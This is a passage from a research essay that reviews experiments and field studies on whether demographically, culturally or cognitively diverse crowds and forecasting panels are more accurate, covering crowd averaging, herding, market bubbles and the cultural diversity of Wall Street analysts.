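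A multinational panel is also less likely to meet two of the framework's assumptions. One is that every member is already calibrated, so the organiser first has to correct for any differences in how people use the probability scale. The other is that everyone who sees the same evidence draws the same conclusion from it. *Partial Information Framework* acknowledges that personal interpretations differ, but leaves them out because organisers would find them very hard to measure.

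The most likely mistake is to assume that forecasters who live in different places have different information. Suppose forecasters in Nairobi and Toronto both give an 80% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by June, on a question where an uninformed person would say 50%. If they have independent evidence, the combined forecast should be 94%. If both have read the same company announcement, it should stay at 80%. If an organiser publishes 94% in the second case and the system fails, the forecast gets a worse Brier score (0.89 instead of 0.64).

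## Experiments that compare mixed and uniform crowds

Researchers can test whether people from different backgrounds make different errors by asking a few hundred people the same questions separately. They then draw crowds at random from this pool, some with people from one background and others with people from two, and average each crowd's answers. They repeat the draw many times. Because all the crowds come from the same pool, comparing them shows the effect of mixing backgrounds, provided people from one background aren't better at the task than people from the other.

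### Seven surveys of social groups

*Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* applies this method to social groups. De Oliveira Chen and Nisbett considered someone who wants a better estimate but can ask only a few people, most of them alike. They ran simulations and seven surveys in North America. According to the University of Michigan, participants completed nine judgment tasks, including predicting the points in a football game between rivals, the votes for presidential candidates, other people's opinions on political statements and the ratings of two dozen books.

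The researchers then averaged the answers of eight randomly chosen people at a time. They took one characteristic at a time, such as gender or race, and compared crowds of four people from each of two groups with crowds of eight people from the same group (described in Baars, 2021, *The value of maintaining diversity when selecting experts*, a bachelor's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam).

A simple calculation shows why a small mixed crowd wins only if identity predicts judgment, at least moderately, and the groups' averages bracket the truth. Suppose two groups estimate a percentage, and the estimates within each group have a standard deviation of ten points, so that about two-thirds of them fall within ten points of the group's average. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for crowds of eight:

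| Where the two groups' averages lie | Typical error of a uniform crowd | Typical error of a mixed crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point below the truth and 1 above | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 points below and 2.5 above | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 points below and 4 above | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 points above and 10 above | 6.1 or 10.6 | 8.3 |

In the top row, the groups barely differ and mixing them has almost no benefit. In the second row, the groups differ by half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a moderate effect, and the mixed crowd's typical error is 18% lower. The bottom row has the same gap, but both groups guess too high. In that case, a mixed crowd does about as well as a uniform crowd picked at random, and clearly worse than a crowd drawn only from the better group.

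Real social groups rarely met the conditions. The uniform crowds did nearly as well as the mixed ones, and when the mixed crowds did better, the margin was typically very small. Baars notes that estimates varied more within the groups than between them. Chen and Nisbett suggest that people who expect women and men, or liberals and conservatives, to judge such things differently may be stereotyping them. Nisbett thinks the link between social background and judgment is often weak, so nobody can assume in advance that a diverse crowd will be wiser.

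This is the most direct evidence against recruiting by demographic category, but it doesn't settle the question for an international panel. Liberals and conservatives in Ohio live under the same government and can easily follow each other's news, while forecasters in Jakarta and Toronto may share much less.

The crowds were also small, so individual mistakes made up much of their error. With eighty people instead of eight, the typical error in the second row of the table would be 2.7 points for a uniform crowd and 1.1 for a mixed one. So a difference between groups that hardly matters in a crowd of eight could matter in a panel of hundreds, as long as the groups err in opposite directions.

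### What people expect from mixed crowds

Most people expect a diverse crowd to predict better than a uniform one. For *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, Chen and Nisbett asked people to guess how different groups had answered some of the earlier questions. They asked 201 online workers what conservatives and liberals had predicted for Ted Cruz in the Ohio primary, and how many points fans of Ohio State and of Michigan had each expected Ohio State to score. They asked 64 people at a festival how women and men had estimated the share of attendees planning to see a female folk show.

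Participants also said whether crowds of similar people, crowds of different people or neither would be more accurate. The correct answer was neither.

| Topic | Expected the diverse crowd to win | Correctly expected no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 58% | 18% |
| Sports | 56% | 17% |
| Entertainment | 84% | 10% |

People overestimated how much identity affects judgment, imagining, for instance, that fans' loyalties would distort their predictions more than they did. But even these exaggerated beliefs didn't justify their expectations. Chen and Nisbett built crowds from the imagined estimates as if they were real, with 36 estimates per crowd for politics and sports and 16 for entertainment. For Cruz's vote, the diverse crowds missed by 28.87 points and the uniform ones by 28.85. The football results were almost as close. Diversity helped only for the festival, where it reduced the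 error by about a quarter.

The likely explanation is a lack of bracketing (guesses falling on both sides of the true value). Someone may believe that conservatives expected more votes for Cruz than liberals did, but still think both groups guessed too high.

*The Diversity Heuristic* reports a similar expectation about creativity. Across eight preregistered studies, 5,530 participants judged teams of mixed race and gender to be more creative than uniform teams, even when they had a financial reason to predict accurately how real teams would do in a creativity contest. Creative work differs from estimating a number, but the result suggests that an organiser's confidence in a mixed panel is poor evidence that the panel is better.

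### Twins and candy jars

Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues (2024) reported a more favourable result for diversity in *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser*. They showed Israeli twins photographs of nine jars and asked how many candies each held. The jars contained between 120 and 607 candies, and each twin guessed alone. The first study had 316 participants with an average age of almost 12, and the second had 286 with an average age of 16 and a half. Twenty-seven pairs took part in both studies.

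The researchers averaged the guesses of each pair of twins. They then paired every child with every other child in the same category except their twin, and averaged each pair's guesses. The related and unrelated pairs contain exactly the same people, so if the unrelated pairs do better, it can't be because their members are better at guessing.

Among identical twins, unrelated pairs were more accurate than twin pairs by 0.11 standard deviations in both studies. The unrelated pairs' guesses were further apart, less correlated, and more often on opposite sides of the truth. Among fraternal twins, pairing a child with a stranger instead of their sibling made no significant difference. For same-sex fraternal twins, the unrelated pairs were more accurate by 0.06 standard deviations in the first study and less accurate by 0.09 in the second.

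Barneron and colleagues conclude that genetic diversity makes crowds wiser. The effect is small, and the difference between identical and same-sex fraternal twins was statistically significant only in the second study. The finding also has little practical value for a panel, which is unlikely to contain identical twins. Fraternal twins share about half of their genetic variation, and Barneron and colleagues suggest that this leaves them different enough that being related doesn't make their combined guess worse.

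The results for fraternal twins are more informative about background. These children usually have the same parents, home, language and neighbourhood. If a common upbringing made people err in the same direction, replacing a twin with a stranger should have helped, but it didn't. This is weak evidence against the idea that background shapes errors, at least when counting candies.

The study could not measure the effect of cultural differences between countries, because the strangers were also young people in Israel. There is no obvious reason why growing up in Haifa rather than Hanoi would affect someone's estimate of how many candies are in a jar, but it could easily affect what they know about how Vietnamese factories use AI.

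### Mixing ways of thinking

If background is a poor guide to how people think, an organiser can try to directly change how they think. Steffen Keck and Wenjie Tang tested this in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*. They randomly assigned some participants to follow their intuition, with seven to ten seconds per answer, and others to reason carefully, ignore first impressions and take as long as they liked. A control group received no instructions about how to think.

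In the first study, 152 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events. In the second, 98 people gave the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for the 48 group-stage matches of the 2018 football World Cup. In the third, 3,695 Americans each guessed one person's weight from a photograph. These are the average errors for crowds of ten:

| Task | Analytical | Intuitive | No instructions | Half analytical, half intuitive |
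|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates (error in years) | 100.61 | 99.16 | 94.23 | 77.07 |
| World Cup matches (Brier score) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Weights (error in pounds) | 27.57 | 33.91 | 29.24 | 20.75 |

The mixed crowds did best every time. In the weight study, their average error was 20.75 pounds, 29% below the control crowds' 29.24. This was the task where intuition made individuals less accurate, with a single intuitive guess missing by about 39 pounds and a single analytical one by about 32.

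Crowds of thirty analytical judges missed by 27 pounds on average, and crowds of thirty intuitive judges missed by 33. If the two kinds of crowd had always erred in the same direction, a half-and-half crowd would have missed by about 30 pounds. It missed by only 20, so on many photographs one kind of judge must have guessed too high and the other too low. The manipulation produced the bracketing that social groups in the American surveys rarely showed.

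In the other two tasks, too, errors were more correlated between judges of the same kind than between an analytical and an intuitive judge. When judges estimated dates, the average correlation was 0.18 between two analytical judges, 0.07 between two intuitive judges and −0.03 between one of each. For the football matches, Keck and Tang measured each error as the distance from the probabilities implied by betting odds. The correlations were 0.79 and 0.83 within the two groups and 0.41 between them.

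This is a large effect for a change of instructions, and the study doesn't fully explain it. Keck and Tang did not observe which rules or information people used, so it is unclear why quick guesses about someone's weight so often err in the opposite direction from slow ones. The estimates are also imprecise. For crowds of thirty, the mixed crowds' advantage over the analytical ones could plausibly be as small as 1 pound or as large as 14.

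On the football predictions, every crowd in the study, including the mixed ones, did worse than a person who gives each of the three possible outcomes a one-third chance, which always produces a Brier score of 0.67. Mixing helped poor forecasters, but this result doesn't show that it would improve a panel of good ones. Keck and Tang also expect mixing to fail on tasks such as formal logic, where intuition is much less accurate than analysis.

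Their explanation for why their crowds benefited, when Chen and Nisbett's mostly didn't, is that they changed how people made judgments, while demographic differences often come with no difference in how people think. A panel forecasting AI could use the same idea without relying on gut feeling, perhaps by asking half of its members to extrapolate from recent benchmark results and the other half to start from how earlier technologies spread. It is unknown whether the two groups' errors would differ as much, because experienced forecasters may already use both methods.

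### Confidence across cultures

Most studies that compare countries have looked at how sure people are of their answers. Other researchers have found much the same as J. Frank Yates and colleagues did in the three-country quiz described earlier. According to *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments*, people in China and several other Asian countries, including India but not Japan, tend to be more overconfident than Americans. The pattern also appeared in research that accounted for how many questions people answered correctly, which matters because a group can look more overconfident just because it found the questions harder. The paper also cites a study with conflicting results.

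If the pattern holds, a panel could gain from mixing members with different levels of confidence. In the example below, mixing improves calibration only if one group is overconfident and the other is underconfident. Suppose certain events happen 70% of the time. If members from one country forecast 80% and those from another forecast 90%, their expected Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.25. An equal mix of their forecasts is 85% and scores 0.23, which is worse than the first group alone. If the first group had forecast 60% instead, the mix would be 75% and score 0.21, which is better than either group.

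Underconfidence is relatively rare, according to *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures*. A mixed panel is therefore more likely to combine two groups that are overconfident to different degrees, and its overconfidence falls between theirs. Correcting each group's probabilities using its record of scored forecasts is a better remedy than mixing the groups.

The differences between countries may not be stable enough for even this correction. *Overconfidence is universal?* tested Japanese, Hong Kong Chinese, Euro-Canadian and East Asian Canadian participants while varying the subject, how much people knew about the task, and whether they earned money for doing well. Some combinations produced overconfidence, some underconfidence and some accurate self-assessment. The populations also differed in how strongly they responded to incentives, so a gap between two countries in an unpaid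 quiz might change if participants were paid for accuracy.

The same work criticises how earlier studies measured overconfidence. Many compared how highly people in each country ranked themselves against others, without subtracting how well each person had actually done. A skilled group that ranked itself accurately could therefore look overconfident. Some studies also confused this belief about rank with precision, which is how certain people are. Precision matters more for a panel that collects probabilities, since forecasters rarely have to say how they compare with others.

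Another common measure, average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, can hide errors that cancel out. For example, a forecaster might state 90% confidence on half of the questions and 50% on the other half, but get 70% right in each half. Their average confidence and success rate are both 70%, so they get a perfect score of zero, even though each stated probability was off by 20 percentage points.

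The choice of questions also matters. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* describes the argument that quizzes produce overconfidence because their writers pick too many tricky items. Rome, for example, is farther north than New York, although its milder climate suggests the opposite. People who judge latitude by climate will usually be right, but not on a quiz full of such exceptions. When researchers sample questions at random from a natural set, such as all pairs of large cities, overconfidence often shrinks or disappears. A question that is tricky in one country may also be easy in another, so a quiz written in one country can create a difference between cultures that other questions would not show.

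Even a real difference on a quiz may not carry over to decisions. *Revisiting the Causes of the Pull-to-Centre Effect* reports an experiment in which Chinese participants took a confidence quiz and then did an ordering task, in which a seller chooses how much stock to buy before knowing demand. Overconfidence on the quiz did not explain their orders. One suggested reason is that the orders affected their earnings and the quiz did not. This is one sample and one kind of decision, but AI panels that pay for accuracy, as LEAP does, resemble the ordering task more than the quiz.

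### Pooling estimates from several countries

The calibration studies don't report how strongly errors correlate between countries, which matters most for a mixed panel. They report how accurate or confident each country's participants were on average, but the benefit of averaging depends on whether a Chinese participant and an American one miss the same questions in the same direction. Two countries' errors could be nearly independent or almost the same, whether or not their calibration is similar. Researchers could calculate the correlation from existing data wherever people in several countries answered the same questions.

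Experiments that compare pooled estimates from mixed-nationality and single-nationality crowds are hard to find. Baars made a small attempt, using an online survey in which 162 people each answered 15 estimation questions about food, money, geography, world records and assorted measurements. Baars repeatedly drew groups of six people who were either alike or mixed in one respect (gender, age, education or nationality). If mixed groups contain more varied judgments, their members' answers should correlate less, but Baars found no significant reduction in correlation.

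The survey found no difference between nationalities, but this is weak evidence that none exists. It had only 162 respondents and sorted them into Dutch, non-Dutch and dual nationals with a Dutch passport. The non-Dutch category could include both a Belgian student and an Indonesian engineer, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference between two countries.

Diversity has a clearer benefit when people's positions give them different knowledge. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems*, ran an experiment with local stakeholders of a fishery. They present it as evidence that diverse groups better represent how the parts of a fishery and its ecosystem depend on each other. People who catch fish and people who manage the stock see different parts of this system. All the participants were local, so the benefit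 did not require people from different countries.

The experiment concerned how a fishery works now, however, and people who understand a system better don't necessarily forecast its future better.

### From quick estimates to forecasts years ahead

Short estimation tasks can make crowds look more accurate than they usually are. Jack Soll asks students at Duke University's Fuqua School of Business to estimate the value of the nickels that fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. Their guesses range from $20 to $2,000, but the average is $70 and the correct answer is $69. Crowds had a more modest advantage in a larger study, *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. On average, the crowd's answer was more accurate than about 65% of the individual answers.

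How much a crowd helps also depends on the kind of question. In Keck and Tang's control groups, people's errors had an average correlation of 0.16 on historical dates and 0.90 on football probabilities. Going from one person to the largest crowd therefore cut the average error by 58% for dates but only 12% for football. With a correlation of 0.90, 31 people are equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasters. If forecasts about AI are more like the football probabilities, adding similar people will improve them very little, and a group with different errors would help more than the experiments on dates and candies suggest.

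When people forecast years ahead, unpredictable events cause errors that the forecasters share, and diversity cannot remove those errors. Most tasks in these experiments don't have this problem because the answer is already fixed when people guess, as with the weight of a person in a photograph.

More time could increase or reduce the benefit of a diverse panel. Someone with seven seconds to answer can use only what comes to mind. A panel member with several weeks can read government statistics in Portuguese or call a hospital in Recife, so local knowledge could help more. But in those weeks, everyone could also find the same English-language report and adopt its number. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger because they kept participants apart and rarely gave them a reason to do research. The participants were also mostly students, children and online workers rather than experts.

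Short tasks let researchers learn the answers at once, ask dozens of questions and assign methods of thinking at random. An AI panel could use part of this approach on forecasts that resolve within a few months. Like Barneron and colleagues, its organisers could use existing forecasts, regroup the same people into single-country and mixed crowds of equal size, and compare the errors. They would need enough members from each country and enough scored questions, but no new recruits or changes to how the panel works.

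## Experiments in which forecasters influence one another

Panel members who can read each other's forecasts may learn from them, which makes each person more accurate, or copy them, which makes everyone's errors more alike. Suppose ten people each have an expected squared error of 100 and their errors correlate at 0.2, so their average forecast has an expected squared error of 28. They then discuss the question, which cuts each person's error to 60 but raises the correlation to 0.6. The error of their average rises to 38, even though each person has become more accurate. If the discussion had cut individual errors to 30, with the same correlation of 0.6, the average's error would have fallen to 19.

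A panel's mix of backgrounds could affect how much forecasters copy and learn from one another. People may check a stranger's claims more carefully than a friend's, which would reduce copying. They may also misunderstand or ignore strangers, which would reduce learning.

### Trading in mixed and uniform markets

A price bubble forms when traders push an asset's price well above its true value. In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) tested whether ethnically mixed markets are less prone to bubbles. They randomly assigned 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America to 30 markets of six traders: 16 uniform markets, where everyone belonged to the locally dominant ethnic group, and 14 mixed markets, where at least one trader came from an ethnic minority.

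The six traders sat in a waiting room, where they could see one another, and then went to separate cubicles. Everyone received the information needed to calculate what the stocks were worth. Before trading began, each person named prices in ten hypothetical situations so the researchers could measure their skill. During ten rounds of trading for real money, the traders saw every bid, offer and sale on a screen, but not who had made it, and they couldn't talk.

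Prices matched true values 58% better in ethnically mixed experimental markets than in ethnically uniform ones. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the gap was about 30 percentage points in Southeast Asia and 28 in North America. Traders in the two kinds of market were equally skilled beforehand, but trading improved accuracy in the mixed markets and reduced it in the uniform ones, where people were more willing to accept offers above the true value. Evan Apfelbaum, one of the researchers, says in *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014) that the loss of accuracy in uniform markets was the more prominent effect.

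Levine and colleagues think that people place too much confidence in the decisions of others from their own ethnic group. On this account, minority traders didn't need special knowledge, because their presence made everyone more careful. In the theory of averaging, by contrast, a newcomer helps by contributing a forecast with different errors. The researchers also report that traders' errors were more alike in ethnically uniform markets, but the evidence for this is weaker, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold.

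Varma (2014), in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, found the theory persuasive but not the experiment. No market consisted entirely of minority traders, so the design can't separate the effect of a mixed market from the effect of having minority traders. Members of a minority who choose to train in finance might be unusually talented. The skill test before trading partly answers this objection, but it was unpaid and tested stock pricing rather than trading. Varma also pointed out that the uniform markets in Southeast Asia were more accurate than the mixed ones in North America. Levine and colleagues attribute this difference to education, which would mean that the traders' education mattered at least as much as whether the market was mixed.

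The North American markets were the researchers' own replication of the Asian ones. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, and similar findings have often failed to replicate. *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?* (Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) retested 17 claims from other market experiments, using 166 new markets and 1,544 participants. Only three of the 14 originally statistically significant results held up, and the average effect was 2.9% of its original size. One of the results that failed was the claim in *Thar SHE Blows?* (Eckel and Füllbrunn, 2015) that markets with more women have smaller bubbles. The 58% figure for ethnic mixing comes from only 30 markets and could also shrink considerably in a larger test.

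Mixing traders of different cognitive ability can also make prices less accurate. Hanaki, Akiyama and colleagues (2017), in *Diversity in cognitive ability and mispricing in experimental asset markets*, compared six-person markets made up of high scorers on a cognitive ability test, low scorers, or three of each. Mispricing was greater in the mixed markets, and an earlier version of the paper was titled *Diversity in Cognitive Ability Enlarges Mispricing*.

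### Confidence in uniform groups

Other experiments suggest that people in uniform groups are overconfident. *Rethinking the Baseline in Diversity Research*, by Apfelbaum, Phillips and Richeson, describes one in which groups read the clues to a murder mystery and chose a suspect. Members of mixed groups were more confident when their group had chosen the right suspect than when it hadn't, while members of uniform groups tended to be highly confident either way.

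Apfelbaum and colleagues also cite a mock-jury study by the psychologist Samuel Sommers, in which all-White juries made more factual errors about the trial and considered a narrower range of information than racially mixed ones. These examples favour diversity, but Apfelbaum and colleagues acknowledge that more than fifty years of research has found both benefits and drawbacks of mixed groups, with few consistent patterns.

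### Forecasting world events in online groups

In *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan (2021) studied groups that forecast real political events, unlike the experiments in which people traded a stock of known value or solved a murder mystery. They surveyed 193 people on 29 traits, including age, race, education, politics, recent travel and performance on a reasoning test, and calculated how much each pair of people differed across all of them. The half of the sample nearest the middle became the core participants. The researchers randomly assigned each core participant to work with either the most similar or the most dissimilar of the remaining people, in groups of about five or about 25.

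Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions from an IARPA forecasting competition. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, lists them. One asked whether a Loya Jirga, a grand assembly, would meet in Afghanistan before 8 September 2018. Participants first gave a probability without looking anything up. They then searched the web alone for a short time and revised it. Finally, they discussed the question in a group chat, agreed on a joint forecast and each gave a last private one.

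Before the web search, how similar two people were did not predict how closely their forecasts correlated. Afterwards, two people's forecasts correlated less the more their traits differed (*r* = −0.39). Similar people may have used similar search terms, or search engines may have shown them similar pages. This is the best evidence so far that background can affect forecasts through the information people find, even when it makes no difference to their first guesses. However, Pescetelli and colleagues had not predicted the result, and they advise caution until somebody replicates it.

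The search made forecasts more varied but hardly more accurate, while discussion improved accuracy much more. On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, the groups' median forecasts scored 0.31 at first, 0.29 after the search and 0.14 after the discussion.

The benefit of working with dissimilar people depended on the size of the group. These are the estimated Brier scores of the combined private forecasts after discussion:

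| How people worked | With similar people | With dissimilar people |
|---|---|---|
| One group of about 25 | 0.160 | 0.091 |
| Several separate groups of about five | 0.070 | 0.101 |

Diversity helped large groups and hurt small ones. It may have helped large groups because a large, varied group is more likely to include someone with relevant knowledge, such as what a Loya Jirga is. But that doesn't explain why small groups of dissimilar people did worse than small groups of similar ones. The best score came from taking the median forecast of each of several small groups of similar people, then the median of those medians. Keeping groups apart stops a mistake in one discussion from spreading to the others.

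The evidence for these differences is weak. The top row of the table compares one large group of each kind, and the bottom row compares six groups with four. The effect of diversity and its dependence on group size were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. Seven of the eight events didn't happen, so any group that settled on low probabilities through discussion would have scored well. Pescetelli and colleagues found no tendency toward low probabilities in the first guesses and doubt that discussion created one, but eight questions are too few to be sure.

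### When varied opinions lead to herding

People who discuss a question often end up with more similar answers, which researchers call herding. Navajas, Armand and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, asked whether this happens more in groups whose members initially disagree more. They showed eight paintings to 650 students in Buenos Aires, who privately estimated the market price of each. Groups of five then discussed four of the paintings over video, with two minutes to try to agree on a price for each. Afterwards, everyone privately revised all eight estimates.

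A group that starts with a wide range of estimates may show a narrower range later just by chance. To avoid this, the researchers measured each group's initial disagreement on the four paintings it never discussed, and its herding on the four it did. They also measured herding in proportion to the initial spread, so groups whose members started far apart didn't score higher just because they had more room to converge. Across the 114 groups they could analyse, those with more initial disagreement herded more (*r* = 0.33). The researchers then formed artificial groups from 100 people who had revised their estimates without discussion. Only 3 of 10,000 simulations with these groups produced a correlation that large.

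Herding can be sensible. If four other people give very different prices, they may have drawn on different evidence, and someone who knows little about art has good reason to listen. People may also herd because they feel embarrassed to be far from everyone else. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it did not test whether herding made the groups more accurate.

Whether herding harms a panel depends on where its members move. Suppose five people forecast that 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90% of firms will use a certain AI tool, and the true figure is 45%. Their mean forecast is 50%. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the forecasts become more alike but the mean stays at 50%. If everyone moves halfway towards a persuasive colleague who said 90%, the mean rises to 70% and the panel's error grows from five points to 25.

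Navajas and colleagues measured how much people's estimates differed, while Levine and colleagues varied the ethnicity of the traders in their experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other. Members of an international panel could both scrutinise each other closely and start with very different forecasts, and the two effects would then work against each other.

### Simulating trust and conformity

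In an experiment with real people, it is hard to tell whether a mixed group behaves differently because of how its members treat each other or because they think differently. A computer simulation can make everyone identical except for a group label. In one model, simulated people (agents) repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each agent tries whichever option it rates higher, sees its own results and its neighbours', and updates its estimates. The agents succeed if they all settle on the better option within a set time.

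The agents belong to two groups and give less weight to results from the other group. The weight, *w*, runs from 0 (ignore them) to 1 (trust them fully). If an agent's existing estimate of an option is equivalent to *α* successes and *β* failures, and an agent from the other group reports *s* successes in *n* tries, the new estimate is:

Estimated success rate = (*α* + *ws*) / (*α* + *β* + *wn*)

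An agent that starts with five successes and five failures estimates the option's chance of success at 50%. If it then receives a report of eight successes in ten tries, its estimate rises to 65% with full trust in the report and to 60% with half trust.

When every agent could see every other agent's results, the agents did worst with almost no trust between the groups and second worst with complete trust. Intermediate trust worked best, especially when the groups were about equal in size. With complete trust, an unlucky run of results can lead everyone to abandon the better option, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. With some distrust, a few agents keep trying the better option. When agents had only a few neighbours, misleading results already spread slowly, so distrust helped little and eventually did harm.

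A second simulation added pressure to conform. Agents weighed their own beliefs against what other group members were choosing, and the presence of outsiders weakened this pressure. Mixed groups did better than uniform ones when the pressure was slight, because agents with unpopular beliefs acted on those beliefs, but did worse when it was stronger, because they often split into two camps.

The simulations show that demographic diversity could help without any difference in knowledge or reasoning, but the programmers built in the key social effects by making agents trust outsiders less and feel less pressure around them. The agents also don't differ in expertise or status, and they get new results after every choice. A panel forecasting AI use in 2030 may wait years to find out that it was wrong, so preserving a minority view would help only if someone found new evidence for it in the meantime.

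### Private polls and shared reasons

The results on trading, herding and trust don't apply when an organiser polls members privately and shows them nothing from the others, because members can't copy, scrutinise or conform to one another's forecasts. A member from another country can then improve the combined forecast only through their own forecast. The relevant finding from these experiments is that dissimilar people's forecasts became less correlated than similar people's after they had searched the web alone, since members of a private panel also do their research alone, though usually with much more time.

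The other results matter more for a panel that circulates written reasons. The traders saw only anonymous offers, but they knew who was in the market. Members of an international panel might therefore read anonymous reasons more sceptically if they know the panel is mixed, although nobody has tested this. Unlike a bare price, written reasons also give readers something to check. The risk is that members who disagree widely and feel unsure will converge on the most persuasive argument.

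An organiser can get much of the benefit of discussion while limiting this risk by dividing the panel into small groups that don't see each other's work. Members would forecast privately, then read the reasons of a few others in their group and forecast again. Scoring both rounds would show whether sharing helped, and whether it helped mixed groups more.

The second-round average would also need less extremizing than the first, because members who have read each other's reasons share more of their evidence.

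## Financial and economic forecasters of different origins

Stock-market analysts provide a larger test of mixed panels than any experiment. Every year, sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokers, publish forecasts of thousands of companies' profits for investors, and each company later reports its actual profit to the cent. Data companies combine the forecasts for each company into one number, the consensus. Nobody designs the group of analysts covering each company, but it works much like a forecasting panel, and some groups are more culturally mixed than others.

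The strongest support outside the laboratory for cultural diversity comes from financial and economic forecasting. *Cultural Diversity on Wall Street* (Merkley, Michaely and Pacelli, 2017) compared the consensus forecasts of culturally mixed and uniform groups of analysts from 1994 to 2013.

### Counting cultures by surname

Merkley and colleagues looked up each analyst's surname in a scholarly dictionary of American family names, immigrants' passenger lists, and a genealogy website's data on where people with the name live today. They picked the most likely country of origin and assigned it to one of ten cultural clusters from an international study of leadership: Anglo, Germanic Europe, Nordic Europe, Latin Europe, Eastern Europe, Latin America, Southern Asia, Confucian Asia, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. They could classify 15,383 surnames, about 90% of the total.

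Their main measure of diversity is the number of clusters among the analysts behind a company's consensus forecast. Four analysts called Cooper, Walsh, Schmidt and Chen would count as three clusters, because English and Irish names both belong to the Anglo cluster. The average company had about six analysts from 2.8 clusters.

Accuracy is the size of the consensus error relative to the share price, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

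Accuracy = −|forecast earnings per share − actual earnings per share| / share price

If analysts expect a company to earn $3.00 a share, it earns $2.50, and its shares cost $50, the accuracy is −0.01, meaning an error of 1% of the share price. The average error in the sample was also 1%.

Merkley and colleagues then ran a regression on 55,117 company-years (one company in one year) to estimate how accuracy varied with the number of clusters. They compared companies within the same industry and held constant the year, the number of analysts, and the company's size, profitability and share-price volatility, among other things.

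### How much another cluster was worth

Each additional cluster was associated with a drop in consensus error of about 11% of the average error. For the company with $50 shares, the consensus would miss by about 44 cents instead of 50. Each additional analyst was associated with an improvement of about 1%.

The median error, however, was only 0.3% of the share price, and three-quarters of the errors were below 0.7%. A minority of very large errors raises the average to 1%, so much of the gain could come from avoiding a few of those.

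The benefit also shrank as groups became more mixed. Merkley and colleagues estimated a second equation that included the square of the number of clusters. The table shows what its rounded coefficients imply, again relative to the average error:

| Clusters before and after | Change in the consensus error |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 26% smaller |
| 2 to 3 | 18% smaller |
| 3 to 4 | 10% smaller |
| 4 to 5 | 2% smaller |
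| 5 to 6 | 6% larger |

By these estimates, almost all of the benefit comes from the first few clusters, so a panel that already includes people from four or five cultural regions would gain little or nothing from a sixth.

Diversity mattered more for companies that are hard to forecast, namely those that are small, have few analysts or have volatile share prices. One more cluster was associated with an error about 5% smaller at a company whose daily share returns had a standard deviation of 1.8%, and about 15% smaller at one with a standard deviation of 3.5%. The gap is partly because volatile companies have larger errors to reduce, but the pattern still fits the idea that diverse forecasters help most when public information is scarce.

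All of these figures, including the 11% gain per cluster, come from the 2017 draft. The abstract of the journal version, *Cultural diversity on Wall Street* (2020), reports the same overall conclusion but does not give a figure for the gain per cluster.

### Companies that lost an analyst

A company with varied analysts may also be easier to forecast for some other reason, so Merkley and colleagues used mergers and closures of brokerage firms to address this. When two brokers merge, they may have two analysts covering the same company and drop one. That decision probably has nothing to do with the mix of cultures among the other analysts following the company, so it changes the mix more or less by accident.

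Merkley and colleagues studied 3,262 cases in which a company lost an analyst this way. In some, the departing analyst was the only one from a cluster, so the group became less diverse, while in others the number of clusters stayed the same. Losing a cluster was associated with accuracy that was 16% worse, relative to the average error, among companies that started with two clusters and 6% worse among those that started with three.

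This is the best evidence in the study that diversity causes accuracy, but it is fragile. The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so a result this large would arise by chance almost one time in ten. The equation also implies that at companies with four clusters, losing one was associated with a consensus roughly 4% to 7% more accurate. The estimates therefore imply that the effect reverses at higher levels of diversity, although Merkley and colleagues describe it only as weaker.

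The groups that became less diverse through the accident were also more likely to be small, and a small group loses more from any departure. If a company has two analysts from two clusters, losing either one removes a cluster, but if it has ten analysts from two clusters, losing one usually doesn't.

### Who covers which company

Analysts or their employers choose which companies to follow. Oil and gas producers averaged about four clusters, and banks averaged 2.3. A company that sells around the world and publishes detailed accounts might both attract varied analysts and be easier to forecast. Comparing companies within an industry only partly solves this problem.

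Merkley and colleagues therefore also compared each company with itself in other years, which reduced the gain per cluster from 11% to 4%. When they looked only at year-to-year changes, the gain fell to 2% and was barely distinguishable from zero. These stricter comparisons may understate the effect, since the number of clusters at a company changes slowly and misclassified surnames account for more of the recorded changes. But the drop suggests that much of the original 11% reflects differences between companies.

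The effect of cultural clusters is also hard to separate from the effect of group size. The number of clusters and the number of analysts had a correlation of 0.83, because each extra analyst may add a cluster. Merkley and colleagues controlled for the number of analysts, but they assumed that each additional analyst helps equally, when the second and third forecasts improve an average far more than the twentieth. The number of clusters also grows fastest as the first few analysts are added, so gains from ordinary averaging can be wrongly attributed to it.

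In a hypothetical example, three companies have one, four and seven analysts, from one, three and four clusters respectively. Culture has no effect, any two analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and one analyst has an expected squared error of 100. By the earlier formula, the expected squared errors of the three consensus forecasts are 100, 62.5 and 57.1. A regression of this form would fit those numbers perfectly, with an estimated reduction in error of 32 for each cluster and an estimated increase for each extra analyst. The distortion is smaller in real data, where groups of the same size differ in their number of clusters, but it is in the same direction.

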